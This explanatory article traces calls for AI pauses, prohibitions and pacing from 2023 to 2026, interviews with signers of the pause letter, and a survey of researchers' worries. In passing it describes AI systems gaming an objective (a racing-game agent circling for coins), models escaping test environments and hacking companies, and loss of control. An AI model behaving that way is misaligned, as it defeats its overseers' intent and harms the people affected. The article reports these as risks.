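# Near-term and existential concerns behind AI researchers' calls for pauses and regulation

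## What the calls asked for, from 2023 to 2026

In public letters and statements, researchers, executives and other public figures have asked companies or governments to slow, halt or supervise work on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These calls became frequent in 2023, within months of the release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, and four of them shaped the later debate.

The first call was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned on large-scale technological risks since 2014. The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about human extinction, two months later. The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. In July 2026, people who work at the AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The title refers to frontier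 models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

| Text | Addressed to | Open to | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | AI labs, then governments | Anyone | A pause of at least six months |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Nobody in particular | AI scientists and other notable figures | That the world treat extinction risk as a priority |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Nobody in particular | Anyone | A prohibition on superintelligence |
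| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government | Employees of frontier AI companies | Tools that would make pacing possible |

A *pause* is a temporary halt to training AI systems above some level of capability. *Pacing* means limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. A *prohibition* is a ban that stays in force until stated conditions are met. A person can support one of these and oppose the other two, so it matters which one a text calls for.

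A *near-term harm* is damage that existing AI systems, or slightly better ones, already cause or could soon cause. Examples include job loss, privacy violations and deepfakes (realistic fabricated audio, images or video of a person). *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of damage on the scale of mass deaths or the breakdown of essential systems. *Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

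"Near-term" describes when a harm happens and "existential" describes how severe it is, so a harm can be both or neither, though people often treat the terms as opposites. If next year's models helped someone build a pathogen that wiped out humanity, the harm would be both, whereas the slow loss of one profession to AI over forty years would be neither. The two concerns already overlapped in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's letter cited a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen that treats current and near-term AI as a possible existential risk factor.

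### The pause letter of March 2023

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), they consulted AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, along with the heads of several nonprofits. Everyone else first saw the text when asked to sign it.

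The Future of Life Institute's open letter begins by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society and humanity. A footnote cites twelve works in support. Some deal with existing language models, such as the "stochastic parrots" paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues and a study of the models' possible effects on the labor market. Others, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, are about AI systems that did not yet exist.

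The signers also say that advanced AI calls for careful planning, but that the labs are instead in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators can understand, predict or reliably control.

The letter then poses four questions. Should we let machines fill our information channels with propaganda and falsehood? Should we automate all jobs, including the fulfilling ones? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outsmart and replace us? Should we risk losing control of our civilization? The first describes something that the models of 2023 could already do, and the last two are about existential risk. The question about jobs fits neither group neatly, because it starts from an ordinary near-term worry, but no system of 2023 could have automated *all* jobs. The signers then raise a concern about power, saying that such decisions do not belong to "unelected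 tech leaders."

The letter then lays down a test. Developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and the bigger the possible effects, the stronger that confidence has to be. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. In support the institute quotes OpenAI, which had written that it might at some point be important to seek independent review before training, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increase their computing power. The signers reply: "We agree. That point is now." (Limiting a growth rate is closer to what people later called pacing than to a pause.)

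The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on all AI labs to immediately pause, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4," OpenAI's newest model at the time. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute clarified that the pause would not affect AI research in general or products already on the market. Since nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4," the institute suggested a threshold based on the computation used in a training run. It also conceded that the governance measures it wanted would take longer than six months. The pause was partly meant to build political will.

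Under the letter's proposal, labs would use the pause to write shared safety protocols with independent experts. Outsiders would audit the protocols, which are meant to ensure that any system following them is safe "beyond a reasonable doubt." Research would shift toward improving the accuracy, transparency, trustworthiness and other qualities of existing systems.

The policy list near the end has seven items, and they answer to different worries:

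- Watermarking and provenance systems would help people tell real media from synthetic media, and would also help trace leaked models.
- Well-resourced institutions would help society cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy."
- Liability would attach to harm from AI of whatever kind.
- New regulatory authorities and a system of auditing and certification could likewise serve almost any purpose.
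- Oversight and tracking of highly capable systems, and of large pools of computing power, makes most sense as an answer to loss of control or large-scale misuse. A deepfake takes little computing power to make.
- Public funding for technical safety research mostly serves the same end.

Readers concerned only about deepfakes or only about extinction could each find a clause in the letter that gave them reason to sign, and the institute seems to have intended this. When critics asked whether it was ignoring present harms, it replied in the FAQs that discrimination, misinformation, effects on labor and concentrated economic power were also "deeply concerning", and that the challenges were not mutually exclusive. A year later, in *The Pause Letter*, its executive director, Aguirre (2024), described a similar mix of risks behind the letter, including digital impersonation, mass automation and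 terrorists building biological weapons. He also noted that the companies had not paused.

The number of signatures on the pause letter can safely be put at more than 30,000, but sources differ on the exact total. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 on March 29, 2023. Six months after the letter was published, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) gave more than 30,000, and Aguirre repeated that number in March 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* has a February 2026 copy of the letter's page with 33,705 signatures, but a later copy of the page itself has 31,810.

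Someone shared the letter on social media before the Future of Life Institute was ready, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. The institute says it then improved its process. It says that its open letters generally go through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. None of these checks limits signing to AI researchers, so the total number of signatures is not a count of them.

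### The extinction statement of May 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale AI risks, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." It does not call for a pause or a law, specify who should act, or explain why AI might cause extinction.

The Center for AI Safety gives its only reasons in the preamble to its short statement, and they are reasons for speaking up. It says that experts and the public were already discussing many urgent risks from AI, but people still found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. A short statement would make that easier. It would also create "common knowledge," meaning that experts who took these risks seriously would learn how many others did, and would know that the others knew it too.

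The May statement's brevity changed who could sign it. The March letter demanded much more and had no support from executives at the major AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the May statement, though they were running the training programs that the March letter would have stopped. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that Meta's leaders did not sign and that the organizers verified each signer by email or personal contact. The center sorts the names into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures." DailyAI (2023) reported 350 signers on the day of release, a small fraction of the March total but a far more selective group.

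The sentence does not mention near-term harms, but in the press release the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" and argued that the world had to face the threat of extinction at the same time.

### The Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute moved from calling for a pause to calling for a prohibition. It released a statement whose signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence," meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in."

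The 2023 letter tied its pause to a particular model and a number of months. The 2025 statement has neither, and it doesn't specify how much agreement its two conditions require or who would judge it. A signer who expects scientists to satisfy the first condition within a few years is therefore agreeing to something much milder than one who expects that they never will. Russell, who signed, said in the launch release that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*; the institute's website now carries the release under a later date).

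The Future of Life Institute gives its reasons in a short context note above the statement. It writes that many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade, and it lists concerns that range from "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment," through losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, to national security and "even potential human extinction." The opening questions of 2023 covered much the same range, but every concern on this list is about a system that did not yet exist. "Economic obsolescence" is therefore a concern about work but not a near-term harm in the sense defined above.

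Anyone could sign, and the institute wanted a wide range of signatories. They include the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry and the actor Stephen Fry, as well as Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reported about 65,000 signatures by the end of that October, some of them from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Later totals differ between the statement's own site, which has displayed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, and the institute's main website, which displayed 134,015 at some point after March 2026. Most of the signatories are presumably not AI researchers.

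### *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026

All signers of the fourth text work at companies that build frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). These companies range from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to small labs such as Thinking Machines and Inherent.

*Pacing the Frontier* gives the most explicit reasoning of the four. It argues that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody can say how much faster AI would then progress, but there is "a real risk" that capabilities will outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems, so society may need "the option to buy time." Each company and country is under heavy competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the means for slowing down together do not exist. The paper therefore asks the US government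 to support joint international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

Jobs, deepfakes, privacy and the word "extinction" are all absent from that argument. The request is also modest, since it doesn't require anyone to slow down now. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stressed that it was not a call to stop. Peter Wildeford, a policy advocate who had talked to many signers, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause." Many readers understood the request differently. The CNN report that ran as ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) opened by saying that the staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI development.

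It is harder to say who organized this statement, which was issued in the employees' name. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the language. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that October, credits Wang with coining the term "pacing."

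The open letter had 1,134 signers on July 28, 2026, the day it was published. By August 2 it had 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. A copy of the first day's list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 867 people under their names or handles and 267 anonymous, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Most are technical staff, but they also include a recruiter and an account executive. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces a tally from the first evening that used LinkedIn's employee numbers to estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic, 3.3% of OpenAI and 1.9% of Google DeepMind had signed. These are small shares, but the signers include several chief scientists and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

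### Text, stated reason and motive

A signer's stated reasons for signing may differ from what the letter says, and the signer's actual motives may differ from both, so none of these texts is a reliable record of what its signers believe.

A few people usually draft the wording, and they want many others to be able to agree to it. thezvi, who admired *Pacing the Frontier*, thought that its drafters had deliberately left out the full scope of the dangers so that people could sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks we face." Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as very likely to be lethal, made the same observation as a complaint. He thought the public would read "address emerging risks" as referring to models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, while signers may have in mind machines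 that displace humanity. If thezvi and Soares are right, the phrase doesn't show which risks a signer is worried about.

Signers of *Pacing the Frontier* gave quite different reasons for supporting it. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed, a reason someone could have with almost any view of the danger. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," which is a much stronger claim than anything in the text. But few signers gave any reason. On the first day, 70 of the 1,134 signers (about 6%) had added a public comment, and they may well feel more strongly than those who had not.

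The same gap existed in 2023. Within days of publishing its letter, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that not all signatories fully agreed with it, and added, "that's OK."

Motives are even harder to determine. An employee may sign out of fear, because respected colleagues did, or because rules that bind every company would also suit their own, and may not know which reason mattered most. Public comments are a poor guide to motives because the writer knows that employers and rivals will read them. Private interviews are somewhat more reliable, and researchers at MIT conducted some with early signers of the pause letter.

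## What early signers of the 2023 pause letter said

In the spring of 2023, two MIT students asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed it. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and that a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter warn about. They all agreed that AI development was moving too fast, and they signed mainly to draw attention to that.

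### Whom the students reached

Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses. They also emailed nearly every early signer connected with MIT, because a message from an MIT address was more likely to reach them. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and spoke with 21 signers in person or remotely. They asked for half-hour interviews and offered two questionnaires, with 20 and 11 items, to people who had less time. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. All of them read and approved the passages about them.

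The Future of Life Institute had personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures in the weeks before publication, and these early signatures gave the letter much of its credibility. Yet the public had heard from only a few of the signers, such as Elon Musk and the institute's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark.

The paper was coursework and was not peer reviewed. About a quarter of the emails led to a contribution, and the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. Because the sample consists of signers, the study can't show how they differed from colleagues who refused to sign. The paper also quotes one non-signer, the retired Microsoft vice president Yu-Ting Kuo, whose remarks aren't evidence of why others signed.

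It is also hard to get numbers from the study. Struckman and Kupiec mostly write "several," "many" or "most" without giving counts. Their questionnaires asked people to rate statements from 1 to 5, such as that a moratorium was necessary, that it would happen, and that unintentionally misaligned AI (AI pursuing a goal its developers did not intend) was a greater concern than maliciously applied AI. But Struckman and Kupiec present the ratings only as charts and draw no conclusions from them.

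The students also describe talking with each signer about the "immediate and non-theoretical facets of AI" that the signer found most disturbing. If they put the question that way, they would have heard more about near-term harms than about extinction. The study is therefore good evidence that some prominent signers had a particular motive, but weak evidence of how common it was.

### Signing without expecting a pause

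Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive who writes about AI and work, doubted that "anybody that signed that letter would actually expect a six-month pause." Some signers did want one. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit," and Simon Mendelsohn, a software developer, thought slowing down would give humanity more time to prepare. But nobody Struckman and Kupiec spoke to was strongly confident that a pause would happen.

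Several signers also disagreed with the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line." Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute of Northeastern University, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signer had not read all of it. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe."

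Baeza-Yates and Vardi signed the letter even though both its request and its reasons seemed wrong to them. Baeza-Yates said it could have a public impact because of who its main signatories were. Vardi saw it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders, including some from industry, said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Both men valued the letter for its prominent names and publicity, and the six-month demand was almost incidental to them, so their signatures are very weak evidence of which policy they preferred.

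The finding about apocalyptic fears needs care because Struckman and Kupiec took the phrase "apocalyptic scenario" from an anonymous respondent and applied it to a large majority without giving a count. MIT News quotes the journalist Will Knight, who concluded in *Wired* that "relatively few were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity." His conclusion covers only a "looming" threat. Vardi told the students that "doomsday is not upon us" and that he was not saying whether it was coming. A signer can hold that view and still think the chance of extinction is high enough to deserve serious work.

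At least one interviewee, James Koppel, who trains professional software engineers, was mainly afraid of extinction. He argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

### Three audiences

Some signers wanted the attention of the developers. Many interviewees did not regard the people building the models as villains. Phillip Isola, an MIT computer scientist who had spent a year at OpenAI, blamed competition. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought a pause unlikely, partly because companies did not trust one another to join it. A public letter might help such a company justify a delay, since it could point to hundreds of experts. Reiner said that the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious," and he believed that it had slowed them, though he conceded that nobody could know. Perilli thought this was naive, because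 people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do intellectually) would not let researchers or ethicists get in the way.

Other signers wanted to reach regulators. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol. Signers disagreed about how much governments could do. John Edwards, an emeritus professor at Aston Business School, thought governments generally understand technology only as a source of tax revenue. Isola was encouraged by how quickly the Biden administration was moving: "They'll probably mess it up, but it's better than ignoring it."

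Struckman and Kupiec write that apparently every interviewee signed with some hope of improving public understanding of AI. Chuck Anderson, a computer scientist at Colorado State University, blamed poorly reviewed publications and the popular press for misunderstandings about what AI could do. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed. Koppel said he would do a lot to "convince one person to take AI risks more seriously." The two men disagreed widely about which risks were most pressing, but both signed partly to draw attention to them.

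### Hasty deployment of systems nobody understands

Nearly every interviewee said their fears came from companies releasing models that even experts could not explain. Camilo Rojas, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, said the models were so hard to interpret that "we have often no idea what they're doing." Alessandro Saffiotti, who heads a robotics laboratory at Örebro University in Sweden, found it extremely dangerous that people might still use them in ways that directly affect human lives.

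Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training an AI system through rewards), explained that it is dangerous for a designer to specify an objective without knowing in advance how the system will maximize it. Struckman and Kupiec illustrate this with a racing game. An AI player told to maximize its score might circle endlessly, collecting coins that keep reappearing, and never finish the course. This is harmless in a game, but a far more powerful system could make the same kind of mistake in the real world.

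Several signers also saw a failure of professional standards. Winfield called the approach "just bad engineering" and asked people to imagine "move fast and break things" as a motto for the railways. Barto said that a civil engineer with a new bridge design would not simply build it and let the public try it out. Isola was more sympathetic, saying that consequences are very hard to foresee and that many people take the pragmatic view that regulation has to wait for the first catastrophe. Rosman objected that waiting might not work for AI. Developers normally release software, see what goes wrong and revise it, but with AI they could reach a point where they have only one chance to get something right.

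This shared worry underlies both near-term and existential concerns. Developers who cannot explain a model will struggle to stop it from stating falsehoods today and to guarantee that a much more capable successor stays under control. That helps explain how Vardi and Koppel could sign the same letter.

Every respondent was hopeful about some part of the field, such as drug discovery or wider access to education, and none signed the letter out of dislike for AI.

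### The harms they named

Struckman and Kupiec sort the signers' more specific worries into direct effects, which come from the models' behavior or people's misuse of them, and indirect effects on work, power and the environment. The middle column of this table shows how many people raised each worry, in the students' own words.

| Harm | Raised by | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and manipulation | "Multiple signatories" | Propagandists use AI to sway politics |
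| Unhealthy attachment | "Several interviewees" | A user bonds with a chatbot that acts as a coach |
| Breakdown of trust | "Several" | People believe only what they hear face to face |
| Bad actors | No estimate | Criminals clone a voice and fake a kidnapping |
| Job displacement | "Most interviewees" | AI does creative and white-collar work |
| AI colonialism | "Multiple interviewees" | Poorly paid workers abroad moderate disturbing content |
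| Concentration of power | "Many signatories" | A few companies outgrow most states |
| Environmental effects | "Very few signatories" | Models use large amounts of energy and water |

Job displacement was the most common of these worries. Samuel Tenka, a doctoral student at MIT, felt "vaguely threatened" because AI only had to be good enough, not match human thinking, to replace people in many jobs. Perilli, who had recently represented a major automation product at the software company Red Hat, said he had never felt such a risk to jobs in all his years as a technologist. Vardi expected automation to spread to white-collar work. Others were less gloomy. Reiner thought many new kinds of work would appear, and Alejandro Bernardin, a computational biologist in Chile, was generally optimistic but wondered who would pay him if he had no job.

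Rosman said that widespread unemployment could lead to economic instability and perhaps violence, because people without work have no stake in the success of their society. Reiner worried about "cognitive offloading," the habit of handing more and more mental tasks to machines, and wondered what would be left for the average person to do.

Signers' concerns about bad actors ranged from petty crime to mass killing. Vardi expected more and better phishing emails. Rosman worried about fake kidnappings in which criminals use a short recording to deepfake a relative's voice. He also worried that people might use AI to produce toxic agents "that could kill large amounts of people," and mentioned an experiment in which researchers had used language models to synthesize ibuprofen. Isola was most worried about countries adapting the models for war and entering an arms race. Struckman and Kupiec count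 all these harms as direct effects of AI as it existed at the time, so they place a good deal of concern about catastrophic risk under present problems rather than existential fears.

Barto noted that a respectable journalist retracts mistakes, and asked how a chatbot could do anything similar. Kuipers said that society depends on people being able to trust products and sources, and that losing this trust could do huge damage. Baeza-Yates saw attachment to chatbots as a more personal but no less serious problem, and brought up a man in Belgium whom a chatbot may have encouraged to kill himself.

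Some signers objected to the money and power that large companies were gaining. Winfield objected that these companies were making vast sums from publicly funded science without sharing the wealth. Reiner said that a very few companies were on the verge of becoming more powerful than the largest nation states. Perilli worried that people all over the world would end up using an assistant shaped by the outlook of a privileged young white man at a top university. Winfield was also angry that moderators in Kenya review traumatic material for Meta's platforms on low pay and without psychological support.

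Only a few people mentioned the environment. Winfield thought it absurd to develop ever more complex AI during a climate emergency, and the entrepreneur Arvind Tiwary cited an estimate that ChatGPT uses half a liter of water for every 20 to 50 questions.

The word "privacy" appears only once, when an anonymous respondent lists it among the things the internet had affected. Kuo, the non-signer, comes closest to expressing a concern about it. In 2015 his team at Microsoft published a facial recognition system without imagining that government agencies would use it to harm citizens, and he regrets it. Signers may have assumed that privacy was a problem with data in general, or the interviews may not have turned to the subject. The letter's opening questions and policy list also omit privacy, so a letter on another subject might have attracted people who cared more about it.

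### What they wanted instead

No signer in the study thought that the free market alone could be trusted with AI, but they were far apart on how strict regulation should be:

- Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop. He wanted regulators to be able to examine the data and methods behind a newly released model.
- Barto favored strong regulation of industry that left research alone.
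- Rosman wanted transparency, oversight committees and limits on public access to the largest models. He also suggested that models above a certain size should not be trained on some subjects.
- Vardi, Isola and an anonymous respondent, with varying confidence, raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.
- Koppel did not think it safe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4.

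The signers' concerns about AI did not always predict how strict they wanted the rules to be. Vardi told the students that the task was to deal with "the clear and present danger," yet he was willing to mention AI alongside nuclear weapons. Koppel fits the more expected pattern, in which people who fear extinction want the harshest rules and people who care about present harms want mild ones.

The signers agreed more about the culture of computer science. Barto remembered being excited when his early systems did something unexpected, but found such surprises less appealing in products used by the public. Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, said people who work hard to gain a power tend not to think enough about what to do with it, and suggested that technical universities might require some philosophy.

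### What other signers wrote

Signers outside the study published similar reasons. Their accounts were not affected by how the students chose participants or what they asked, but signers who publish their reasons are also a self-selected group.

The Future of Life Institute had consulted Bengio on the letter. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, published on his website, he wrote that he had signed to alert the public, that there was little hope of slowing the technology giants, and that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. His main reasons for signing were that people could use machines that pass as human to manipulate politics, and that increasingly powerful tools could concentrate power in a few hands. He took long-term risks seriously but distanced himself from much of the writing on "long-termism," the view that people should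 give great weight to the far future, because harm to people alive now was more tangible. He also wrote that signing a letter on one subject did not bind him to his co-signers' other opinions.

Murray (2023), writing for the University of California, Irvine, quoted two more signers. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist, doubted that anyone could implement a real pause worldwide but thought the letter was useful for raising awareness. His colleague Padhraic Smyth worried that researchers lacked the tools to work out what a trained model could do.

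Even Tegmark, who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop companies from working toward models more powerful than GPT-4. In Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström said that a six-month pause was neither realistic nor sufficient and that the signers had proposed it "for concreteness, to get the discussion going." Both men were speaking after the pause had failed to happen, when it was convenient to say that nobody had expected one. Bengio's and Baldi's doubts are better evidence of what signers expected, because they expressed them while the outcome was still open.

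Other signers took the request more literally. In the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, Russell said a pause was needed for regulation to catch up, because technology was moving fast and governments slowly. Robert O'Callahan (2023), an engineer at Google, wrote in *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter* that he signed because he agreed with the letter and thought its proposals were likely to do good. His reasons did not include admiration for Musk or the institute, a wish to give one company an advantage over another, or confidence that the pause would happen.

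O'Callahan then went through the risks that led different people to support the letter. He doubted that AI was certain to destroy humanity, but he thought the possibility alone was a good reason to adopt the letter's measures. He also expected that society would need time to build defenses against malicious people using AI for scams, hacks and warfare. He thought mass unemployment and other social and economic problems, taken together, were also sufficient reason to slow down. A survey that asked people who reason like this for their main worry would get a misleading answer, because they don't have one.

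Sameer Singh, another computer scientist at Irvine, told Murray that poorly understood models could have catastrophic consequences as people came to depend on them, and he worried about a few companies monopolizing the technology. He did not sign, mainly because the letter did not focus enough on "concrete, real dangers and actionable plans." Baeza-Yates also objected to the letter's reasons and its request, but he signed. The two men perhaps hardly disagreed about AI, but they differed over what a signature was for. A signature is decent evidence that someone wanted to be counted among the worried, but it doesn't show which danger worried them most or whether they wanted the policy in the letter. Nor is a missing signature evidence that someone was unworried.

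### Whether they have changed their minds

Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that some signers were walking back their positions soon after the letter was published. Others went on to demand more, and Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) noted that many of those behind the October 2025 call for a prohibition had also signed the 2023 letter.

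The Center for AI Safety lists at least six of the interviewees (Vardi, Barto, Isola, Rosman, Saffiotti and Petersen) as signatories of the May 2023 extinction statement. Barto had signed by the day of its release, about a month after his interview with Struckman. They had not necessarily changed their minds, since the statement asks only that the world give priority to reducing the risk of extinction, and a person can agree to that while expecting humanity to survive. But their signatures count against reading the MIT study as proof that early signers dismissed existential risk.

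Barto has kept to his view about engineering. In 2025, after he and Richard Sutton received the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, TechSpot reported that they had compared AI companies to builders who test a bridge by opening it to the public.

Vardi's position has also stayed much the same, though he has become more specific. In a later podcast interview, *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, Shapira pressed him for the probability that humanity would be extinct by 2050. Vardi put it at less than one percent but warned that people get such numbers out of thin air. He thought it far more likely that "we're not doomed but we are screwed." He expected automation to eliminate many less skilled white-collar jobs and feared that the resulting resentment would deepen political divisions, as he believed the loss of manufacturing jobs had done. He also worried that people who let AI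 write for them would stop thinking, and that young people would prefer undemanding virtual friends to real ones.

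## What AI researchers in general worry about

People who sign an open letter have selected themselves, so their reasons are poor evidence of what AI researchers as a whole think. Several teams have surveyed the wider field, and the two largest surveys seem to conflict, mostly because they asked different questions. One asked researchers for their single greatest worry, and only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk. The other asked for the probability of human extinction or something similarly bad, and half of the researchers put it at 5% or more.

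### One worry each

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked whether the most prominent voices in the public debate represent AI researchers. The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, then emailed a random sample of 99,516 in June 2024. The survey closed on July 22 with 5,318 completed responses, of which the team analyzed 4,260.

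The survey pool included people who build AI models, scientists in other fields who use AI, and social scientists who study it. About 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organizations, and 81% were men. They worked in 92 countries, with a quarter of them in the United States, but the questionnaire was only in English.

The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left a blank box for the answer. It read the 3,718 answers and sorted them under 51 codes, such as "privacy" or "hype." Some people mentioned several things, so an answer could receive up to three codes. The table shows the four most common codes and seven less common ones.

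| Code | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | People using AI to do harm on purpose |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content, such as fake videos |
| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human labor |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair outcomes from AI systems |
| Privacy | 4.0% | Exposure or exploitation of private information |
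| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI follows human values and stays under control |
| Power concentration | 3.9% | A few dominant actors controlling AI |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Slowing progress | 1.0% | AI progress stalling or pausing |

No single worry dominates. One respondent, whose answer was classed under malicious use, worried about criminals, armies and corporations using AI for their own benefit, even if it was much less intelligent than the rogue superintelligence that did not concern them. Another feared that AI might replace white-collar jobs entirely and that this time there would be no way out. About 1.4% of respondents had no worries, including one who wrote that AI is "just a software."

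O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" whose harms come mainly from how people deploy it. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's summary for a general audience, answers "Our survey suggests not." That answer goes too far, because a researcher who considered extinction a serious danger but misinformation a slightly more pressing one would probably have written only about misinformation. The 3.4% estimates how many researchers put existential risk first, so it can't show how many take it seriously.

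### Adding up the codes

The 3.4% also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. Someone afraid of losing control of AI might write about extinction, misaligned goals, superintelligence or the loss of human agency, or might just say that we are not ready for what is coming. Each of these has its own code. The five together come to:

3.4% (existential risk) + 4.0% (alignment and control) + 2.0% (advanced AI) + 1.6% (safety) + 1.0% (disempowerment) = 12.0%

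This is a maximum, because an answer with two or three of these codes counts two or three times in the sum. The share of answers with at least one of them could be as low as 4.0%, the size of the largest code. Some of the answers may not be about catastrophe. The team's example for "advanced AI" is from a respondent who only called artificial general intelligence (AGI) the "most interesting" worry.

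Adding up the near-term harms in the same way gives 27.2%, which is also a maximum. It comprises misinformation (8.8%), jobs (7.1%), bias (4.5%), privacy (4.0%), manipulation (1.9%) and fraud (0.9%). On these totals, near-term worries outnumber catastrophic ones by a little more than two to one. Comparing the 27.2% with the existential-risk code alone would give a ratio of eight to one.

Malicious use and misuse could add up to 20.5 points, but they don't clearly belong on either side, since a criminal might use AI to clone a voice or design a pathogen. Many of the remaining answers are complaints about hype, the public's poor understanding of AI, or the motives of large technology companies, rather than concerns about either kind of harm.

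The team also asked respondents to choose any number of possible negative impacts from a list. Disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime were the most common choices, as they were when Britain's Office for National Statistics surveyed the public in 2023. Yet only 4.0% of the answers in the blank box were about privacy, and another 1.1% were about training data. Many researchers evidently regard the misuse of data as a harm when they see it on a list, although few would name it first. This may help explain why the signers the MIT students interviewed hardly mentioned privacy.

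### Who gave which answers

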